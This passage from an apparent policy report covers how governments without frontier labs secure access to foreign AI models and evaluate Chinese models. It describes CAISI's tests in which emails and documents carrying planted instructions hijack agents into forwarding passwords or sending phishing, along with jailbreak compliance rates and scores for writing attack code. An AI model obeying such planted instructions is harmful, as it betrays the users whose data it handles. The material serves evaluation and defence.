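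In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Regnier then said the Commission would make sure it received access, if needed, once its powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

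Anthropic offered ENISA access around the end of May, but the two sides still had to agree on terms. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* describes talks about how to guarantee secure access on the European side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* notes that one difficulty was how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The US order interrupted the talks. Even after Washington lifted it, Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved US organisations.

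ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners received it, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). By then a newer version, Mythos 5.1, existed. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA did not get the newer version, and that the British institute reportedly did not either.

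OpenAI moved much faster than Anthropic, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure produced the agreement with Anthropic. The Commission's new legal powers took effect on 2 August, a few weeks before ENISA got access. This timing suggests the powers may have helped, but does not prove it. A country with a smaller market and no such law would have less to bargain with.

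A delay like this matters little to a ministry that wants help with letters, but a great deal to an agency defending a power grid, because attackers may obtain similar capabilities first.

### Washington's request to choose sides

Governments that hedge between the United States and China may also face diplomatic pressure. In 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure supply chains for AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. About two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

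In August, journalists obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to 35 countries that had signed a looser American "AI Opportunity Statement". According to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), the draft warns that the United States would exclude countries from its coalition if they also signed up to China's. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" from the draft, which never names China.

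It is unclear whether Washington ever sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when it would be sent or whether the text would change. The State Department declined to comment on "purportedly leaked" documents. China objected that making countries choose would hold back progress, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026).

Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both the American and Chinese AI initiatives. Haidar (2026), in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks*, described growing pressure on it to pick one. Two months later, *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, still described the country as not having chosen. Kazakhstan wants technology from both powers and a say in the rules. It also has large reserves of minerals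 needed for advanced chips, which gives the United States a reason to keep it in the American coalition that does not apply to most small buyers.

The reported warning is about membership of a Chinese-led organisation, not which models a ministry uses, so it would not obviously apply to a Pax Silica member that downloaded Kimi. Pax Silica is non-binding, and its known benefits are shared investment opportunities and joint projects. None of the reports describes a guarantee that members will keep access to American models. Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were already members in June, and the order still covered their citizens.

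### What downloaded weights protect against

An order like the one in June could not switch off a model that an agency runs on its own machines, because the developer cannot recall downloaded weights. The agency can keep using its copy during a trade dispute, or after the developer changes its terms or goes bankrupt.

This protection covers only the version the agency already has. If Moonshot released nothing after Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models kept advancing, its 93-day gap to the best closed models would grow to 458 days within a year. The model would summarise routine documents as well as before, but the agency would fall further behind on harder work such as software development and cyber defence.

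New releases could stop for several reasons. After the June order, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing weights, The Decoder reports. Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to Chinese models, according to ChinaTechNews. American restrictions could also slow Chinese developers. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a paper on the website of France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (Conseil de l'IA et du numérique), argues that firms such as DeepSeek almost certainly caught up largely through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Without access to the best American models, they would have less to learn from.

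Restrictions on American chip exports would take longer to affect an agency, because the processors it already owns would keep working, but it may be unable to replace them or buy more. Nolan cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. An agency that runs an open-weight model on a rented American cloud is more exposed than one that owns its processors, because it could lose access to the computers even though nobody can recall the model.

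With hosted access, the provider fixes faults, updates safeguards and handles surges in demand. An agency that runs its own copy of a model needs engineers or a contractor to do this work, and the contractor may also be foreign.

### When a fallback is worth its cost

Carney's advice to have more than one option costs money, since a second supplier means another contract, another security review and staff time to check that prompts and software work with both models. A simple rule is to keep a fallback when

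*p × L > C*

where *p* is the chance of a cut-off in a given year, *L* is the loss it would cause without a fallback, and *C* is the yearly cost of the fallback.

Suppose 20,000 ministry staff use a hosted American assistant that saves each of them time worth €15 per working day. A cut-off of 12 working days, as long as the one in June, would cost 20,000 × €15 × 12, or €3.6 million. If the chance of this is 10 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is €360,000, so a fallback costing €250,000 a year is worth having.

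The probability is the weakest part of this calculation, because there has been only one such order, and one case can't give a reliable yearly rate. The ministry can more easily calculate the break-even probability. Dividing €250,000 by €3.6 million gives about 7 per cent a year, or one cut-off every 14 years. The ministry then only has to decide whether it thinks the risk is higher or lower than that.

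The loss from a cut-off depends on which models remain available. In June, for example, Anthropic's older models stayed online. If an older model provided 80 per cent of the assistant's benefit, the loss would fall to €720,000 and the expected yearly loss to €72,000, well below the cost of a second supplier. For an office that uses a model to process welfare payments, a cut-off might cost €40 million, and even a 1 per cent chance of that would justify a second supplier.

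The calculation also assumes that the fallback works when the main supplier fails, which is a poor assumption if both suppliers are American. Suppose 6 points of the 10 per cent yearly risk come from government orders that affect every American developer, and 4 from problems at one company, such as a legal dispute or a technical failure. A second American supplier would help only with the 4 points, while a supplier outside American control, or a downloaded model on the ministry's own machines, would help with all 10.

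| Situation | Yearly risk the fallback covers | Loss avoided | Expected yearly benefit | Worth €250,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-American fallback, no older model available | 10% | €3.6 million | €360,000 | Yes |
| Second American supplier, no older model available | 4% | €3.6 million | €144,000 | No |
| Non-American fallback, older model still online | 10% | €720,000 | €72,000 | No |
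| Non-American fallback for welfare payments | 1% | €40 million | €400,000 | Yes |

A buyer who treated the two American companies as independent would value the second one at about €360,000, because unrelated failures are unlikely to happen in the same few weeks. In this example its true value is €144,000, so the buyer would pay more for the protection than it is worth.

There is some evidence that such failures coincide. In late June, while Fable 5 was offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A ministry that had planned to switch from Anthropic's newest model to OpenAI's would probably have had access to neither. Older OpenAI models did not face the same restriction, so the ministry would have lost quality but not all service.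 Carney, a former central banker, compared reliance on a few AI models with the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

Buying the same model through two American clouds protects against even less, since Anthropic's switch-off applied however customers accessed the model. A Chinese hosted service would be independent of an American order, but many governments' security rules exclude it. The main independent options left are a European developer's model and an open-weight model run on local hardware. Either can replace the ministry's usual model for three weeks, even if it is weaker.

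### Securing imports or building at home

A fallback keeps services running during a short interruption. Governments also have to decide how to reduce the risk over many years, and their advisers disagree about how to do it. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues for securing imports of the best foreign models. *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August 2026, argues for domestic capability. European researchers had the same disagreement within days of the June order.

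Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Center that Europe would not be able to compete with the United States in developing models like Mythos. He wanted Europe to secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted a European "Airbus moment" for AI, with joint investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin also wanted Europe to develop and run its own models, because American ones can be "shut off at any time".

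The June order is a problem for the import strategy because an ordinary supply contract would not have kept Fable 5 online. Anthropic had to obey the directive whatever it had promised its customers. A contract could still secure a refund, advance notice where the law allows it, or guaranteed access to an older model. Only an agreement with the US government could address the order itself, and the government could later withdraw from the agreement.

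Röttger's proposal takes this into account by adding trade threats, but the United States can make its own threats. According to Nolan, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra told *The Parliament* magazine that American pressure had already led the Commission to weaken its plans for buying European technology. Still, the order lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to get it lifted. An exporter that earns a lot abroad will lobby for its foreign customers, which gives big buyers some protection even without a treaty.

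Building models at home would be expensive and slow. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said in June that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the previous two years, and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough power generation. Mistral was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $23.2 billion, while a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 40 times as much. The Commission's plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity would take five to seven years, and the Commission has not confirmed who will pay for its €422 billion package. Hein favours having several European providers, since a single domestic company could also raise its prices or stop releasing weights.

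Mistral Large 4 has since given Europe a stronger model, though not one at the frontier. The model may be good enough for much government work. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford questioned whether closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race, and preferred smaller models that need less computing power.

For drafting, translation and answering routine questions, a government can get most of the protection it wants against losing access from an open-weight model, even a foreign one, and the staff to run it. Training a model from scratch adds little protection as long as other developers keep publishing good weights. If they stop, the argument for domestic or regional development becomes much stronger, and a country that has kept a team of capable engineers can respond faster.

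A model that is a year behind may be of little use for finding flaws in critical software when an attacker has a current one. No middle power can build a substitute for Mythos soon, so governments that need such tools have to negotiate for them. A workable alternative for everyday tasks also helps in those negotiations, because a government that can keep most of its offices running on it has less to lose by refusing bad terms.

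## Who tests foreign models for these governments, and what have the tests found?

A government can test a foreign model itself, share the testing with other governments, or read results that others have published. Some of the most detailed published results on Chinese models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Department of Commerce. An official in Tokyo or Brasília who looks up a Chinese model may therefore be reading an assessment by the government of the country where the model's main competitors are based.

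Most of the detailed results from 2026 measure how well a model can attack computer systems. A cyber security agency needs these results, but they are of little use to a ministry that wants help drafting letters.

### The EU's tests of Chinese models

In October 2026, ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, confirmed for the first time that they were testing Chinese open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the Centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. The Centre's study also covers leading American and European systems. It examines the models' capabilities, limitations and risks, but a Commission official said that safety and security were not the main focus.

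ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said the agency was testing "a couple" of Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models are easier for a public tester with little bargaining power to get, because anyone can download them the day they come out. By contrast, ENISA had waited three months for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

The two bodies gave no scores when they confirmed the work. The Commission said it had no plans to use the Chinese models in its daily work, so the Centre's study was not a trial before a purchase. ENISA and the Centre are building a platform, due by the end of 2026, that may be more useful to buyers. It will let organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health try AI tools on mock networks before connecting them to real ones.

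### Japan's false start with GLM-5.3

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a public information technology agency, has published much more detail. On 30 October 2026 it published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), describes how the first attempt went wrong.

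The institute used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model writes attack code and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code and records what it achieved. The top score, 16 points, is for code that lets an attacker run any program.

On the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. This was odd, because others had reported that the new model was much better at writing attack code. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attack code it had written in those tasks earned no points.

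The institute then changed three settings in the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. Two of them affected whether the model had access to its earlier reasoning, and the third explicitly switched on its reasoning mode. After the changes, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Because the institute changed all three at once, it could not tell how much each one contributed.

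The corrected result put GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, a closed American model, which had scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level of attack on eight tasks, compared with one for Opus and none for GLM-5.2. On 2 October, the institute had concluded that advanced skill in writing attack code had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, but its new figures four weeks later made that conclusion out of date.

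GLM-5.3's run took about 74 hours, and the institute estimated the usage fees at $679, which most governments could afford. They would have more trouble finding staff who can see that 0.61 is an implausible score and work out why.

The benchmark tests V8 alone, without Chrome's other defences, so a high score does not show that a model can take over somebody's computer through the browser. The flaws are also already public and may have appeared in the model's training data. A low score may understate what an attacker could do with a downloaded model, since the attacker can give it better tools and more attempts than the institute did.

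No public record links a purchase to this test. The institute instead wants security teams to combine such results with other data when deciding which flaws to fix first. A ministry could use the result this way even if it never ran a Chinese model itself.

### Britain's early look at Kimi K3

Britain, a borderline case of a country without frontier AI labs, has an unusually experienced tester in its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that the institute's technical credibility gives Britain influence over how the world governs frontier AI. It also advises Britain not to follow any American ban on Chinese open-weight models, because this would most hurt firms that cannot afford the largest American labs' fees.

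Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran a limited set of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

One of these was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while two closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts.

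The simulated network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once given access. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Buyers got this evidence before the weights were due for release, early enough to use it. But the test covered only hacking, and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. No government has publicly linked a purchase to the test.

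The British institute, AISI, also tests open-weight models by itself. In 2026 it examined GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were candidates for the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks when they came out. AISI uses both narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and long simulated attacks, so a model that is good at single steps but cannot string them together will do better on the narrow tasks than on the attacks.

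### Taiwan and South Korea inspect Chinese apps

Some of the evidence that governments cite comes from intelligence services, which have looked mainly at phone apps. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau published an inspection of five Chinese chatbots: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. The bureau worked with two police and investigation agencies to check each app against 15 security indicators, such as excessive permissions and the collection of personal data. Tongyi failed 11 of the 15, and DeepSeek, which did best, failed eight.

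The bureau also reported that the chatbots presented Beijing's position on Taiwan as fact, for example by describing the island as governed by China's central government. It called this bias and disinformation. It also found that the chatbots could produce instructions for cyber attacks.

As with the DeepSeek bans, the privacy findings do not apply to a ministry that runs the model on its own server. The political answers might stay the same if the model learned them in training, or change if they came from filters in the company's app, which are not part of the weights. A ministry planning to run its own copy would have to test that copy with the same questions.

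Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025, before the inspection. The inspection gave the government public grounds for keeping the ban and for warning citizens about four more products.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service did a smaller check of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 and said that it collected too much personal data, including typing patterns that could identify a user. The service also found that the app's answers varied with the language of the question. The app said kimchi came from Korea when asked in Korean, but from China when asked in Chinese. The service had urged government agencies to take security precautions, and several ministries blocked the app that month, mainly citing concerns about data.

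### Joint tests in ten languages

Kimchi is a small example of a general problem for these buyers. Most testing happens in English, but a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Telugu. Few national institutes could check this on their own in more than one or two languages.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of public testing bodies that share the work in joint exercises. One institute leads and writes a common method, then participants translate the questions, run the tests and check answers in languages they know.

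Singapore led the multilingual exercise in 2025, with other participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are phrasings designed to get round a model's refusals.

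The safeguards were generally slightly less effective outside English, and the size of the difference depended on the language and the type of harm. A second AI model marked the answers, and the people who then reviewed them did not always agree with it. A country that relied on automatic marking in its own language could therefore get a wrong result without noticing. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that sounds natural in English can sound strange or harmless in another language.

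In a later exercise, Singapore and the United Kingdom led tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The tests covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly and did not aim to rank them.

No purchase has been publicly linked to either exercise, and neither would have helped a buyer much in choosing between products. The multilingual exercise covered only two models, both now old. Its method has more lasting value, since a Kenyan or Malaysian agency could reuse it on whichever model the agency is considering.

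### CAISI's 2026 tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of assessments of Chinese models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises an April 2026 assessment that found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed until then. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, discloses more than usual about its set-up.

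CAISI puts models on one scale with item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. The overall comparison uses 35 models and 15 benchmarks. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points above it would solve about 91 per cent (odds of 10 to 1).

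CAISI measures such a gap in months by finding an American model with similar ability and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so it was about six months behind overall. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of about four months.

The gap varies widely between kinds of work, so a buyer should also look at the separate results. All the figures below are percentages from CAISI's July assessment.

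| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Writing attack code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus on science questions but was far behind it on long programming tasks. Z.ai had rated the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench's tasks are not public, so they cannot have been in the training data. None of CAISI's benchmarks for this assessment covers official correspondence or questions from the public.

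### Hijacked agents and harmful requests

CAISI's security tests are more relevant to a ministry. An agency might let a model read its staff's email, calendars and documents to arrange meetings or summarise a case. An attacker could then hijack the model by sending an email with instructions that it obeys, for example to forward passwords to an outside address.

CAISI recreates this in a simulated office. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model, with four malicious goals, and hid them in emails, calendar entries or documents. For each combination it picked the attack that worked best in a separate trial run, as a competent attacker would. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. In a second test, with only one malicious goal and one hiding place, CAISI used software that keeps inventing new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight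 models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 plainly malicious questions about cyber attacks that CAISI sent it, even when CAISI added a known jailbreak. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for attack code without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

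CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. It tested the American models through their companies' services, with the companies' extra filters switched on for the safeguard tests. A ministry that hosts GLM-5.2 itself would get roughly the model that CAISI tested, unless it added a filter. The model might behave differently through Z.ai's service, which CAISI did not test.

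Anyone who has a model's weights can also alter the model to remove its refusals. CAISI did not test altered versions and treats its results as a minimum for how easily someone could misuse the model. For a ministry, this risk comes mostly from other people's copies, and it exists whether or not the ministry chooses GLM-5.2.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The paper's researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so buyers have good reason to want someone else to repeat the comparison.

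### DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and party narratives

CAISI's best-known evaluation, also one of its oldest, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in September 2025. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, summarised the main results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

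Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on frontier American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

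The "12 times" figure still appears in arguments about Chinese AI in general, but it describes a DeepSeek model from May 2025. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried a year later. A government that rejected GLM-5.2 because of the DeepSeek figure would be judging it by another company's older model. The ratio also doesn't show how often hijacking happens. The DeepSeek rate would be 12 per cent if the American rate were 1 per cent, but 60 per cent if the American rate were 5 per cent.

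NIST also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. CAISI used a similar measure in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, published in December 2025. It had a list of the party's talking points for each politically sensitive question, and it calculated the average share of them that the model's answer agreed with. An answer that agreed with one point out of four, for example, would score 25 per cent.

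CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about as high as R1-0528's. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so these percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones.

The language in which a model is used therefore matters a lot. The Spanish and Arabic results could somewhat reassure Peru and the United Arab Emirates, but the Chinese result is a concern for Taiwan and Singapore. The results give Kenya and South Korea no direct evidence about Swahili or Korean.

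Kimi K2 Thinking scored close to GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test (89.3 per cent against 89.8) but well below it on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (40.0 per cent against 73.5). Moonshot has since replaced the model several times.

CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do not measure political narratives. A government that wants to know how those models describe Taiwan or Xinjiang has to test them itself or find another source.

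### Can a buyer trust a competitor's government?

One objection to CAISI's work is that the United States is assessing its own companies' competitors. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the president's AI Action Plan requires it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When it published the DeepSeek report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". American models are also foreign to a government such as Brazil's, so it could apply the same warning to them.

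The political measure is one-sided in the same way. CAISI counted how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions but not how often they repeated the US government's. A government in Africa or Latin America could want both figures.

In CAISI's defence, its reports describe the settings, the size of the errors and how it scored each benchmark. It used a prompt from Z.ai that raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10 per cent, and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It has also published findings that do not fit a simple story of American superiority, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and Kimi K2 Thinking's low political score in English.

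Outsiders can check the results on public benchmarks, and several have done so for ExploitBench. The Japanese figures below come from 日本時事新聞, which also gives the GLM-5.3 scores from Z.ai itself and from CAISI. Scores out of 16 appear as percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July 2026 | 21.4% | – | 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | 24% | – | – |
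| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5% | 3.8% | 32.6% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0% | 52.1% | – |
| Z.ai's own test | – | about 54% | – |
| CAISI, best of three attempts | – | about 61% | – |

Japan's corrected score for GLM-5.2 is within half a point of CAISI's. For GLM-5.3, CAISI's figure is higher than Japan's, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task and Japan allowed only one. A model with a 40 per cent chance of succeeding on one attempt has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three. Z.ai's figure lies between the two, so the Chinese developer's and the American government's results broadly agree on this benchmark.

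This agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI rigged the test. It does not prove that ExploitBench predicts real attacks, since everyone in the table used the same 41 flaws. Other tests give some support. The simulated company network also put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses the research group Epoch AI's own cyber index to place GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran its own copy of the model and found strong technical skill, with the best results on short, well-defined tasks.

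Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's hijacking test or its tests of harmful cyber and biology requests, because the questions are private. Keeping them private makes sense, since developers could train their models on published questions. But these tests also produce the results that make Chinese models look most unsafe compared with American ones. A middle power that doubts those results would have to build similar tests itself or persuade CAISI to share the questions with its institute.

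Building one also takes hardware. The version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI ran has roughly 750 billion weights and would need at least ten Nvidia H100 processors to hold them. A government could rent these for a few days, but most would find it easier to read the American report.

### From test results to purchases

These tests have had more visible effect on laws and warnings than on contracts. Republican congressman Darin LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Australia, Italy and Taiwan had restricted DeepSeek months before the report. No middle power is publicly known to have bought or rejected a model because of a CAISI evaluation.

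The United States has gone further in connecting its testers with its buyers. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI helps the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, evaluate AI during procurement for USAi, a federal AI platform.

Japan's Digital Agency chose domestic models for its GENAI platform based partly on its own tests of administrative work. The country's AI Safety Institute did not publish its work on GLM-5.3, which was about attack code, until three months after the trial of those domestic models began.

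## Do a model's values, politics or safety affect the decision?

A model's behaviour can lead officials to set a requirement before they buy, attach a warning to a model they approve, or withdraw a model after users complain about its answers. France, a boundary case because it has Mistral, withdrew one Chinese open-weight model in June 2026 and about a month later began offering another with a warning. The United States provides a detailed example of a requirement set in advance.

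### The French Treasury's trial of Qwen

In early June 2026, the Treasury directorate of France's economy ministry began testing an assistant called HéphAIstos. It ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Nearly 100 of the directorate's 1,300 staff used it daily, according to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026). The assistant had a chatbot, which officials could use with confidential data, and a tool for transcribing speech in several languages.

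Several users reported slanted answers about China. The ministry stopped the trial on 23 June and switched to a Mistral model the next day. It told the news agency AFP that it had observed biases in "certain answers" on Chinese subjects, which does not indicate how common the biases were.

Le Monde and AFP broke the story. L'Informaticien's *Bercy débranche Qwen AI après des soupçons de biais prochinois* repeats Le Monde's quotation from a senior official, who called the choice of Qwen extremely serious because the directorate advises the government on trade policy towards China. The official also argued that software developed under the supervision of the Chinese authorities must have a pro-Chinese bias. The users had objected to answers they had seen, but this second argument would rule out every Chinese model without a test.

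The complaints worked quickly, partly because the directorate employs people who know a lot about China. A tax office might have used the same model for years without asking it anything that exposed the problem. Staff who knew less about China might have believed a slanted answer and not reported it.

Bias may not have been the only reason for the switch. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that on 16 June, a week before the trial ended, the French government barred officials from using tools such as ChatGPT and told them to use a French model. The stated aim was to protect sensitive data. The economy ministry therefore had a substitute available and would have found it awkward to keep a Chinese model even if nobody had complained.

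A similar withdrawal happened in the United States in September. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, removed a search tool based on Qwen the same day internet users drew attention to it. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) recounts this from a Reuters report but does not mention any slanted answer, so the objection may have been to the model's origin.

### A censorship warning on the state's own platform

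Albert API is a service that French public bodies use to connect their software to AI models. It belongs to DINUM, the French state's central digital directorate. DINUM's *Albert API* describes it as an installation of OpenGateLLM, open-source software that the state developed. More than 70 public projects use the service, sending a combined total of over 100,000 requests a week.

DINUM's guide *Modèles disponibles* ("Available models") shows how DINUM handled political behaviour when it offered a Chinese model. The table covers the main text models in the guide as of October 2026.

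| Model | Developer | Total weights | Position on the platform | Censorship warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 117 billion | Large general model | No |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | 128 billion | For partner ministries, on request | No |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral (France) | 24 billion | Due for removal on 1 December | No |
| Gemma 4 | Google (US) | 31 billion | On trial to replace Mistral Small | No |
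| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba (China) | 31 billion | Due for removal on 31 October | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 284 billion | On trial to replace Qwen3-Coder | Yes |

DINUM warns that DeepSeek V4 Flash, as an "extra-European" model, may censor some of its answers. It recommends the model only for writing code and advises against using it as a general chatbot. The trial of the model ran from 26 July to 31 October, partly to find out whether DeepSeek could be kept permanently despite these limits. DINUM asked users for feedback on this point in particular.

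A government body had thus publicly made a model's political behaviour a criterion for keeping it. However, under the timetable at the end of the same guide, developers were already due to replace Qwen3-Coder with DeepSeek on 31 October, the last day of the trial. DINUM could hardly have collected all the feedback, weighed it and found another model by then. The guide predates the deadline, so it doesn't show whether DINUM made the switch.

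OpenAI's and Google's models carry no warning, though they are just as "extra-European" as DeepSeek's. Qwen3-Coder, a Chinese model that was the platform's standard coding model, doesn't carry one either. The guide's readers are mostly software developers, and an official using an application built on Albert may never learn which model wrote the answer.

DINUM does not explain why it chose DeepSeek, but capability is a likely reason. The new model has about nine times as many weights as Qwen3-Coder, and its licence lets anyone use it freely. If DINUM wants good coding help at low cost, it could reasonably think that a model's views on Tibet don't matter for that.

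Many European providers don't give even a limited warning. The university computing centre in Göttingen, whose AI service has funding from Germany's research ministry, offers DeepSeek and six Qwen models to researchers and students. Commercial hosts such as OVHcloud, Scaleway and IONOS also serve Chinese models. Mendès France found that none of the hosts he checked warned customers.

### Mendès France's tests

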